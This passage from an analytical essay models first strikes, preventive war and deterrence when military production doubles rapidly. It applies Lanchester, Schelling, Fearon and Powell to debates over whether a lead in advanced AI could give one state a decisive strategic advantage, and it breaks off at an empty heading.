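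MacKay expects the equations to fit poorly. They describe constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody is likely to keep good daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably cover a series of smaller fights. He still values the model because it makes people think about the conditions of a battle, but he thinks fitted versions are of little use for prediction.

The equations also leave out luck. In Lanchester's model, a side with a 1.07-to-1 advantage and equally good weapons always wins. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) adds random fluctuations to the square law, calculates an attacker's chance of winning, and uses the result to examine the old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's force on each main line of advance. In this model, whether the rule holds depends mostly on the two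 forces' relative effectiveness and on how many losses each will tolerate. If the rule were right, A would need a head start of about 1.6 doubling times, or roughly seven weeks with monthly doubling.

The war in Ukraine is testing this kind of reasoning. Turchin's *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?* uses a model based on Lanchester's equations to forecast that Ukraine will eventually lose, barring a very unlikely event. According to bne IntelliNews' *Who is going to run out of men sooner*, the model's key assumptions are about how much war materiel each side will produce, how that materiel turns into casualties, and what ends the war. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argues that attrition now favours Ukraine, although Russia has three times the population, citing the strain on Russia's war economy and Ukraine's drone strikes on industry deep inside Russia.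 The war has not yet settled the disagreement, but the drone strikes show why a forecast based on production has to allow for attacks on factories.

### The value of a first strike in doubling times

An attack on factories can be measured on the same scale as a head start. Suppose A destroys a share $s$ of B's production base. B has $1 - s$ of it left and has to double its way back to where it was. The strike therefore sets B back by

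$$\text{time gained} = T \times \log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Destroying half of B's factories gains A one doubling time, and destroying three-quarters gains it two. For each further doubling time, A must destroy half of what is left.

| Share destroyed | Doubling time of one year | Doubling time of one month | Doubling time of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1 month | 1 week |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 weeks |
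| 99% | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 99.9% | 10 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |

The faster production is, the less time a partial strike gains. This matters because some parts of a war, such as occupying territory, don't speed up with the factories. Suppose A needs three months after its strike to occupy B's territory, and wants B to have no more factories by the end than it had before the strike. A has to destroy about 16 per cent of B's factories if they double in a year, 87.5 per cent if they double in a month, and about 99.99 per cent if they double in a week.

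A could keep bombing instead of relying on one strike. To hold B's production base at a constant size, A would have to destroy half of it every doubling time. With weekly doubling, this means finding and destroying half of B's factories every week, including any that B has hidden.

The same arithmetic applies if B wants to strike first. A side outnumbered $R$ to one overtakes its enemy only if it destroys more than $1 - 1/R$ of the enemy's force, which is more than half at two to one and more than 87.5 per cent at eight to one. Until B starts its own production, the share it must destroy rises each time A's force doubles, so an attack that is practical in the first week may be hopeless by the third.

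B could overtake A and still lose much of its force in winning. Suppose A has eight units for every one of B's, and B destroys 90 per cent of A's units without losing any of its own. B then outnumbers A by 1.25 to one. If B fights on until A has nothing left, it keeps 60 per cent of its force under the square law but only 20 per cent under the linear law.

A first strike adds little in battle for A, which is already eight to one ahead. Under the square law, A would keep about 99 per cent of its force without one, and destroying half of B's weapons by surprise would raise that by less than one percentage point. If the two forces were equal, they would destroy each other, but the same strike would let the attacker win with 87 per cent of its force left.

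## When a first strike pays and when it does not

Striking first gives the largest advantage in battle when the two forces are equal. But both sides may prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack and still end up fighting.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how this could happen to two rational players. The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

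### A game of holding and attacking

Suppose A and B must each choose whether to attack or hold, without knowing what the other will choose. Their scores are:

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A attacks** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold, A should hold too. If A is sure that B will attack, A should attack, since a score of 1 is better than 0. If A thinks there is a chance $p$ that B will attack, holding is better as long as

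$$4(1-p) > 3(1-p) + p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If attacking a side that holds is worth only 2, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Schelling's general rule compares the losses from two mistakes. In the original game, A loses one point either by attacking a side that would have held (3 instead of 4) or by holding against a side that attacks (0 instead of 1). The larger the loss from a needless attack relative to the loss from failing to attack, the more the sides can suspect each other without attacking.

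Schelling asked whether a small chance that B will attack makes A a little more likely to attack, which then makes B more likely to, and so on. He found that this doesn't happen if both sides are rational and know the basic risks. In his model, each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by accident or because its leader is irrational, and both sides know both chances. If neither chance is above the threshold, both sides choose to hold and the risk of war stays where it was. If either chance is even slightly above it, both attack for certain.

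For example, suppose A never attacks by mistake, but B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake when it chooses to hold. A expects 1.6 points from holding and 1.8 from attacking, so it attacks. B knows this and attacks too, and both score 1. If both had chosen to hold, A would have averaged 1.6 and B 3.4.

A would be better off if it couldn't surprise B. If attacking were worth only 1 to A whatever B did, A would hold and B would know it, so both would get the higher scores. Schelling concludes that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

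The threshold applies to the total risk over a whole confrontation. When Schelling lets the players take turns, the risks on each turn add up. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack each week, the total risk exceeds one half after fourteen weeks. If a side can see at the start that the total is above its threshold, it has no reason to wait, so a long standoff can be dangerous even if the risk in each week is small.

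### Warning systems and false alarms

Schelling did find a way for two rational players to make each other more fearful. He supposes that each side has a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. With a given budget, a commander who demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer real attacks but order more attacks by mistake. If side A becomes more worried about side B, it will usually demand less evidence. That makes A more likely to attack by mistake, so B demands less evidence too.

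This process may settle at a higher level of risk or run out of control, depending on the two warning systems. Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but such an agreement is hard to enforce. A can inspect B's radar but can't see how long B's officers will wait for confirmation in an emergency.

Even a low daily rate of false alarms can matter a lot, because the risk accumulates. If A's system has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of setting off a mistaken attack, the chance over a ninety-day build-up is about 9 per cent. If A gets nervous and loosens its rules so that the daily chance rises to 1 per cent, the chance over ninety days is about 60 per cent. With the scores above, B would then do better to attack.

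In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts this kind of explanation. He thinks that if neither government wants to attack unless the other does, the two could easily solve the problem by talking. He also notes an argument by Robert Powell that no spiral of fear arises between rational adversaries.

I think Fearon is too optimistic about talking. In the game above, A does better if B holds, whether A holds (4 instead of 0) or attacks (3 instead of 1). A would therefore promise to hold even if it planned to attack, so B learns little from the promise. Talking also takes time, and delay is a serious disadvantage in a doubling race.

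### When no peaceful deal will hold

Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should always be a way to divide what two states are disputing that leaves both better off than war would. One reason they may fail to agree is that neither can trust the other to keep the deal.

He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because if one breaks the promise and kills the other, the victim can't retaliate.

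Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and $p_s$ its chance if B does. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what a war would cost each side, as a share of the value of what they dispute. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least $p_f - c_A$, and B only if its share is at least $1 - p_s - c_B$. These two demands add up to more than the whole, so no peaceful deal will hold, if

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

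Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so striking first rather than second raises a side's chance by 40 percentage points. If war would cause each side losses worth 15 per cent of what they dispute, their combined losses of 30 per cent are smaller than that gain. Each side then demands at least 55 per cent, and no deal can give both that much. If each side would instead lose 30 per cent, the combined losses are 60 per cent and each side will settle for 40 per cent. Any deal that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent will then hold.

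This problem of trust depends on whether attacking first raises the odds of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, Fearon finds that the problem doesn't arise, though there is less room for a deal. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care most about survival.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but their countries had been at peace until then with the same military technology. Pre-emptive wars have also been rare. Fearon thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides will keep. His argument from 1914 is weaker for fast production, though, because the balance of forces could change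 within weeks and governments would have no experience of living with such rapid change.

### Why a rising state's promise fails

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more than pre-emptive ones. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when they lead to war. State 1 is rising, state 2 is declining, and they divide a benefit worth one unit in each period. War follows if

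$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

$M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ are what each state can secure by fighting at time $t$. The *discount factor* $\delta$ is how much a benefit in the next period is worth today, as a fraction of its full value. $B$ is the total value today of all present and future benefits, not state B. The left side measures how far power shifts towards state 1 in one period. The right side is what the two states would together save by not fighting.

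To keep the peace, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least as much as state 2 could get by fighting now. It can hand over all of today's benefits, but anything more has to come from promises about the future. Once state 1 is stronger, it can get $M_1(t+1)$ by fighting, so state 2 won't believe any promise that leaves state 1 with less than that. If today's benefits and the believable promises are together worth less than what state 2 could get by fighting now, state 2 attacks.

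State 1 may be sincere when it makes its promise, but it will later have the power and a reason to break it, and nobody can make it keep its word. Fearon points out that state 2 may attack even if it does not expect state 1 to attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a future peace.

If both states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war reduces to

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

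where $\Delta$ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and $d$ is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

Fast production matters because the condition depends on how much power shifts between rounds of bargaining. Suppose A and B start with equal forces, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined forces. A then builds for a month while B builds nothing, and the two governments can't reach a new deal until the month is over. A's chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point if its forces double in a year, 17 points if they double in a month, and 45 points if they double in a week, which is the only case that passes the 25-point threshold.

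Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works in the same way. A's decision to bargain today shifts power to B, because it gives B the chance to strike first tomorrow. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war.

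A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory offset the gain by giving something to other states. With self-replicating production, the rising state would have to give away the least at the start. If A has two factories on day 10 and gives one to B, the two sides are equal. By day 30, A has eight and would have to give away four.

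### Build-ups that nobody can confirm

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know how their relative power will change. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in its military. Their model predicts peace if the state's rivals can see that decision perfectly, because the state won't start a build-up that it knows would provoke a preventive attack.

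If A can hide its investment, it may be tempted to build in secret and present B with a finished arsenal. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that A is building anything. Suppose B would lose 20 units by attacking and 60 if A completed a build-up, and that an attack would certainly end any secret programme. B then does better to attack if it thinks the chance that a programme exists is more than one in three, so it may attack even if it thinks A is probably innocent. If faster production raised B's possible loss from a build-up to 100 units, a chance of just over one in five would be enough.

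In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake says the model's key innovation is a delay between investing in weapons and becoming stronger. That delay gives the other side time to launch a preventive war, as the United States did against Iraq in 2003. In this model, visibility keeps the peace only if B can act on what it sees. If the delay is very short, B may not have time to carry out its threat, even when it can see everything.

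### Whether larger arsenals are safer

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a model of a missile war between two nuclear states to show that an arms race can lead to peace and that disarming can lead to war. The outcome depends on the weapons each side has before and after the buildup or disarmament.

A simple calculation by Schelling shows how larger arsenals could help. Suppose a state must have 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one of the state's missiles.

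| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs | Force ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One half | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | Three-quarters | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | Seven-eighths | 2,400 | 3 |

As both arsenals grow, the attacker needs a wider margin, so a small lead matters less. The same could be true of fast production. Suppose A has eight missiles for each of B's. If B has 800, A can fire eight at each and leave only about three. If both sides then double their arsenals five times, B has 25,600, and about 100 of them survive the same eight-to-one attack.

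Schelling's calculation assumes that the attacker fires everything at once or can't tell which targets it has hit. If A can check the results and fire again only at the remaining missiles, it needs about two missiles for each one it destroys, however large B's arsenal is. A lead of about two to one is then enough to disarm B, unless B fires its remaining missiles between the salvos. Better accuracy also helps A. Large arsenals therefore prevent war only if enough weapons would survive a first strike.

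Intriligator and Brito found that a race to improve the quality of weapons can make a crisis less stable. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, argued that their results depended on questionable assumptions about when states attack and what a nuclear war would be like. His alternative models mainly suggest that disarming to moderate levels would not make war more likely, and in at least one of them mutual deterrence may be impossible. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that changing a model's assumptions can change its results dramatically. That is a fair defence, but a government has little reason to rely on a model whose results depend so heavily on its assumptions.

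### What fast production changes

These models suggest six conditions that affect whether a first strike pays.

| Condition | A first strike pays less if | A first strike pays more if |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of factories | Each side can confirm how much the other is building | Either side can hide a build-up |
| Time from decision to usable force | The rival can match a surge before it matters | The surge ends before the rival can respond |
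| Dispersal | Each side spreads its factories and weapons over its own territory | A few sites hold most of them |
| Decision time | Leaders have days to check an alarm | Leaders have minutes, or leave the decision to machines |
| Ability to retaliate | Enough weapons would survive an attack | A surprise attack could destroy nearly all of them |
| Cost of war | War destroys things that factories can't replace | The winner loses little and rebuilds quickly |

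Visibility can also help an attacker, because missiles can hit a factory that inspectors can find. The safest arrangement would let each side count the other's output without being able to target its weapons. Inspectors might monitor the metal and electricity going into the factories while the finished missiles are moved around in secret. Schelling likewise thought that a state with no plans to attack should want its enemy to see that it has none.

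The time it takes to build a usable force matters mainly relative to the time a rival needs to notice, decide and respond. Fast production shortens the build-up but does not speed up parliaments or intelligence agencies. A government could save time by letting machines order the response, but it would then have less chance to catch a false alarm.

Fast production should make dispersal easier, since each new factory can go somewhere else. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. It then has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying every site if there are ten, but only a 0.6 per cent chance if there are a hundred. The first few weeks are therefore the most dangerous, when a side has only one or two factories. Dispersal does not help if it mixes the two sides' weapons together, as in Gubrud's crowded oceans and orbits.

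The effect on retaliation depends on what the factories make. Schelling regarded a weapon that can hurt people but can't damage the enemy's forces as profoundly defensive, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. Machines that hunt for hidden missiles give their owner a reason to strike first. A general-purpose factory could make either, and could perhaps switch overnight, so even an accurate count of factories might not reassure a rival.

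Fast production probably reduces the winner's losses from war, as Phoenix and Treder argued. If war would destroy only 5 per cent of what the two sides dispute, a shift of just over 5 percentage points, instead of 25, would meet Powell's simplified condition. But factories can't replace dead people, so the winner's losses stay high if the loser can still attack cities.

Very fast production can be stable. Suppose A and B both have factories that double every ten days, inspectors report on them daily, and each side has hidden missiles that could devastate the other after any attack. If A begins a surge, B sees it and responds within a day, when A's forces are only about 7 per cent larger. If chances of winning again match shares of the combined forces, A's chance has risen by less than two percentage points. Striking first might raise A's chance of winning from 45 to 55 per cent, but war would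 inflict losses on each side worth at least 30 per cent of what they dispute, so neither Fearon's condition nor Powell's is met.

Now suppose the machines are the same, but there are no inspectors and neither side is sure its forces would survive a surprise attack. A has one factory at a remote site. B's older arsenal gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, and its analysts expect that to fall to 10 per cent within a month. If war would destroy a fifth of what they dispute, the 50-point shift is twice what Powell's condition requires. B can end the programme this week by destroying one building, but in ten days it may have to find and destroy two. A can work this out too, so it has a reason to attack B's airfields first, even if it only wanted to be left alone. B might also attack a fertiliser plant if its analysts thought it was probably a weapons factory.

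## The view that a leader can win without attacking

A state that expects its lead to keep growing has less reason to attack its rival. It can wait until the rival has no hope of resisting and then offer terms, or grow until the rival no longer matters. This view comes mostly from writers on AI, who argue that a lead of months could become a decisive strategic advantage.

Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thought that if one project reached strong superintelligence months before any other, it might have time to stop its rivals and set up a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

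Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar claim in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

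Both claims leave open how the leader would win. Aschenbrenner hoped for a deal in which the United States, once it was clearly going to win, would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept limits on the spread of the technology. The deal would avoid a war, but the adversaries would sign it because they knew they would lose if they fought. A leader that had outgrown everyone else economically might not need to threaten anyone.

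### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson examined this possibility for Forethought in August 2025. He thinks AGI would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. Without trade or copying, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

The first difficulty is that the leader's rivals can trade with each other and grow as one bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and such a bloc could include the countries that produce the other 75 per cent. If both sides followed the hyperbolic path described earlier, the bloc would double its output while the United States grew by only 20 per cent. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. If it started with 60 per cent, it would have about 67 per cent after its output doubled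 once, 75 per cent after two doublings and 90 per cent after four.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying the American share of 25 per cent by eight would give 200 per cent, so he presumably means that American output would rise eightfold relative to everyone else's, which gives 73 per cent. The comparison is rather weak, because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output, and a similar rise is harder for a country that already has a quarter. A bloc could pass half more easily, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than that.

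No country makes everything it needs, though. Different countries carry out different steps in making advanced chips, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate the steps it lacked. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of total output would stay the same, and its output would soon recover if growth were fast enough. Recovery would take about 19 months if output doubled steadily every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week. Since the leader could withstand a break, it might also be able to negotiate trade on terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

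This argument relies on the break hurting both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world produces 40. If the leader depends more heavily on foreign suppliers, its output might fall to a fifth while theirs falls only to a half. The leader would then produce 12 units to their 20 and could no longer outgrow them.

### Keeping the technology at home

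Davidson takes technology diffusion more seriously than any other objection. A laggard can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also take apart any chip, phone or robot they manage to buy.

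The leader's own companies would help the technology spread. AGI would give the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services abroad. An American system might tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a large lead in AI.

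This matters for weapons as well as for wealth. A robot factory in Germany adds to what Germany could produce in a war, whoever owns it. The United States could therefore have a much smaller lead in usable forces than in AI.

To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run to raise its future share of world output. Davidson doubts it would normally do this, because American companies want the revenue and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks it might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would need a monopoly on the best AI, extremely fast production and a government that left it alone.

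Davidson also considers whether countries would avoid outgrowing the others for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

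He tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, so his conclusion assumes that they would not.

### Making a lead permanent

Even a country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach its production ceiling, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a much higher ceiling than any country limited to the Earth's resources.

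If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 90 per cent of world output would take 90 per cent of them and keep its lead for good. A country with 60 per cent would get only 60 per cent, unless the first to arrive could shut out the others. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could do that.

At this point, winning without attacking may become hard to tell apart from attacking. The leader, A, could fill empty orbits with solar collectors without harming anyone. But if A blocked or destroyed collectors that B sent up, B would probably regard that as an act of war.

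### A model of when a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models two blocs, a leader and a follower, to see when an early lead in AI lasts. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions also track a gap in other capital.

Once the initial head start has ended, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

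$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

Here $x$ is the gap in AI quality and $z$ is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. If $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative, each gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. The other two numbers work in the leader's favour. The leader learns from using its AI, at a rate set by $\beta$, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate set by $\rho$. When both $\lambda$s are negative, the gaps close only if

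$$\lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

Suppose each gap would close at 20 per cent a year by itself. The product on the left is then 0.04, so the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho$ both exceed 0.2. A leader can therefore keep pulling ahead even if its AI doesn't improve itself. When hardware is scarce, investment can create a similar loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns from it and earns still more.

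Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the gap tends to close and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

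| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold lead, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold lead, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an enormous lead more common but has almost no effect on whether the gap eventually closes. The table omits about 28 per cent of the runs. In those runs the lead was the kind that grows, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

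These shares depend on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$, so they shouldn't be read as odds. The range runs from -0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value means that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, which is enough in this model to make the gap grow. Every value in the range was equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that the gap would grow. The top of the range depends partly on Sytsma's assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain from automating AI research after the follower copied it.

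Of the 2,024 runs that produced a 100-fold lead, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive $\lambda_x$, only 82, or about 5 per cent, produced such a lead. The model therefore gives little reason to expect leads that large unless AI progress compounds faster than rivals can copy it.

The lead also grew fairly slowly in the model. Even when AI progress sped up further AI progress, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold lead. The hardware figures reflect how long people now take to build chip plants and data centres, so we can't learn much from the results about factories that double in weeks.

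Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort to slow both the leader's AI and its hardware prevented a 100-fold lead in only 6 per cent of cases where AI progress was self-reinforcing, but in 68 per cent of other cases. Acting earlier generally worked better. The model does not include war, and Sytsma leaves open whether such an economic lead would bring political or military dominance.

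### Small gaps and stolen models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They grant that very advanced AI might let a state dominate a rival that had only today's systems. But the rival would probably have much better systems by then. On a numbered scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

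A laggard could stay close by stealing the leader's model *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It would then have the finished system without having to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can keep out the most determined states. They think a company would be very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. A laggard could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which anyone with ordinary paid access can collect.

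But B would still have to build factories after stealing A's weights. Suppose B steals A's AI twenty days after A starts its first weapons factory, and B needs ten more days to build its own first factory. If production doubles every ten days, A still has eight factories when B has one. The theft has stopped A's lead from growing further, but B is no better off than in the original example, where A had a thirty-day head start.

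Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, so that better AI would do little for a state that couldn't build them quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that AI alone would be decisive in the near future, but it no longer applies if AI can run factories that build more factories.

They have another objection that does not depend on manufacturing. A state has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its own AI. If AI improved very rapidly, its owners would have less time to make it safe and could lose control of it, in which case no state would have won.

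### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that leaks might come too slowly to help the laggard. He assumes that progress will resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If so, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough to do the same at the faster pace.

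He doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up by the same factor, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own.

Kokotajlo also explains how a project could lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Suppose A makes 12 discoveries a month and B makes 10, and both keep theirs secret, while everyone else together publishes 100 a month. After ten months, A can use 1,120 discoveries and B can use 1,100. A has made only about a tenth of all the discoveries but can use more of them than anyone else, and its lead grows every month. Kokotajlo puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of future at 30 per cent or more, though he says he isn't very confident in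 the argument.

The time B needs to copy A's factory gives A a head start. A three-month delay would matter little if production doubled every year, but if it doubled every ten days, A would be ahead by 512 to one. Technology that spreads quickly by ordinary standards could therefore still reach B too late to help.

This assumes that B's engineers work at human speed, but B may have good AI too. If people would need a year to copy a machine, and A's technology is advancing 30 times as fast as normal, A makes 30 years' worth of progress during that year. If B's AI can copy the machine ten times as fast, A makes only three years' worth. Kokotajlo's argument works best when the laggard's AI is far behind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be.

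Secrets may also be harder to keep in industry than in a laboratory. Kokotajlo recalls that Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, and he attributes the failure to whole economies being leakier than AI projects. Thousands of robot factories would be more like an economy than a project, though full automation would leave fewer workers to bribe.

### Why the laggard may not wait

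If A's lead is growing, A has a good reason to delay an attack. For example, if forces are proportional to output, the country that starts with 60 per cent of world output would keep about three-quarters of its forces under the square law if it fought at once and won. If it waited four doublings, until it had 90 per cent of output, it would keep more than 99 per cent of its forces, and its rivals might give in without a fight.

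A's patience depends on its lead continuing to grow. If A expects B to steal its technology next month, or is nearing its production ceiling, it may decide to strike while it is well ahead. When technology spreads easily, A is less likely to gain lasting dominance but has more reason to use a temporary lead quickly.

A's growth makes A patient, but it may also give B a reason to attack, even if A never plans to. This applies particularly if A grows faster than the two governments can negotiate. In this example, B's share of the combined forces falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. If B's chance of winning falls by the same 30 points before they can reach a new deal, and war would destroy a fifth of what they dispute, Powell's condition for a preventive war is met. If they can renegotiate after every doubling, the shift each time is only about 8 points, and peace can hold.

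Aschenbrenner's deal would not necessarily prevent this. He wanted to offer it once the outcome was clear, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, but B's best chance to stop A would come before then. Like any rising state, A could also break its promise of noninterference once it was stronger. A could reassure B by sharing its technology early, but to outgrow B, it would have to keep that technology from spreading.

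## The view that nuclear weapons keep a first strike from paying

On this view, a lead in production gives A little advantage over a nuclear-armed B, so B may not need to stop A from outgrowing it. If B has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, A could have eight or eight hundred times as many drones as B and still lose its largest cities by starting a war.

James Fearon defends the view in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could threaten most of its people. Following Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed war mainly by removing that step.

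Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. Fearon thinks its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. He expects that even an extremely productive AI-driven arms industry would likewise not let its owner conquer such a state, or coerce it much.

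Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what they are disputing. A might still seize a border district that B doesn't value enough to risk nuclear war. But if A's drones were about to overrun B's capital, B could raise its bid by using a nuclear weapon. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that preventing nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe, which should worry a leader who plans to win with drones alone.

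Fearon's older bargaining model shows why retaliation matters so much. In the model, a first-strike advantage rules out peace only if it exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. Striking first can't raise a side's chance of winning by more than 100 percentage points, so some peaceful deal is always possible if those losses would exceed the value of everything the two sides dispute.

The attacker's losses depend on how many of the defender's nuclear warheads survive the first strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore argues that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear deterrents.

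### How close to perfect a strike must be

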